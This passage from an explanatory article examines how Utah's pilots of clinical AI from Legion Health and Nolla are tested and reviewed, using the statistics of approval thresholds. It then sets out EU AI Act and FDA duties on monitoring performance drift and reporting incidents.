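The first stage has limits too. A system with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of getting all of the first 100 prescriptions right. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has an explicit threshold for loosening review. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 renewals before it can proceed, which allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with 1% of its decisions in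 the long run, the AI has an 89% chance of passing. If they would disagree with 3%, it has a 13% chance. The test is therefore reasonably strict, but the company has to pass it only once, before review loosens.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure were exactly 96%, the AI would have only about a 3% chance of passing Legion's test. This doesn't show that Nolla's AI is worse than Legion's, since two good dermatologists may well choose different creams for the same face. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sensibly expects companies to publish, every quarter, how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. It also expects companies to report the performance figures that triggered each move to a new stage. This approach is weaker if reviewers see the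 AI's choice before making their own, because they may be inclined to accept it.

Responsibility is clearer in Nolla's case than in most of the cases above. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. The state gets monthly safety and performance data and holds a monthly meeting about it, where it can ask for changes, but it still relies largely on the company's own data.

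### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the organisation that sees drift and the one that can fix it. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and generally keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The high-risk list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The clinic's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only books appointments, but it might be if it decides who needs to be seen first.

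Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They generally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. When the AI is part of a medical device, separate rules for those devices cover much of this reporting.

As passed in 2024, the Act applies most of its high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers will need to check the Act's current amended text before relying on any of these dates. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

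In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on its existing rules for medical devices. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it recurred. For AI, the agency also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specific kinds of update, together with the tests each update must pass. The FDA can impose monitoring conditions on an individual device. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that applicants describe how they will monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to detect drift in devices already in use.

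It isn't settled whether these rules apply to Nolla. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's general rules set a required detection rate for drift or a maximum delay in detecting it. The reporting deadlines start only when someone knows about an incident. The clinic could take the full 40 weeks its nurses needed to detect a doubling of dangerous advice and still meet the deadline if it then reported any serious harm within 15 days.
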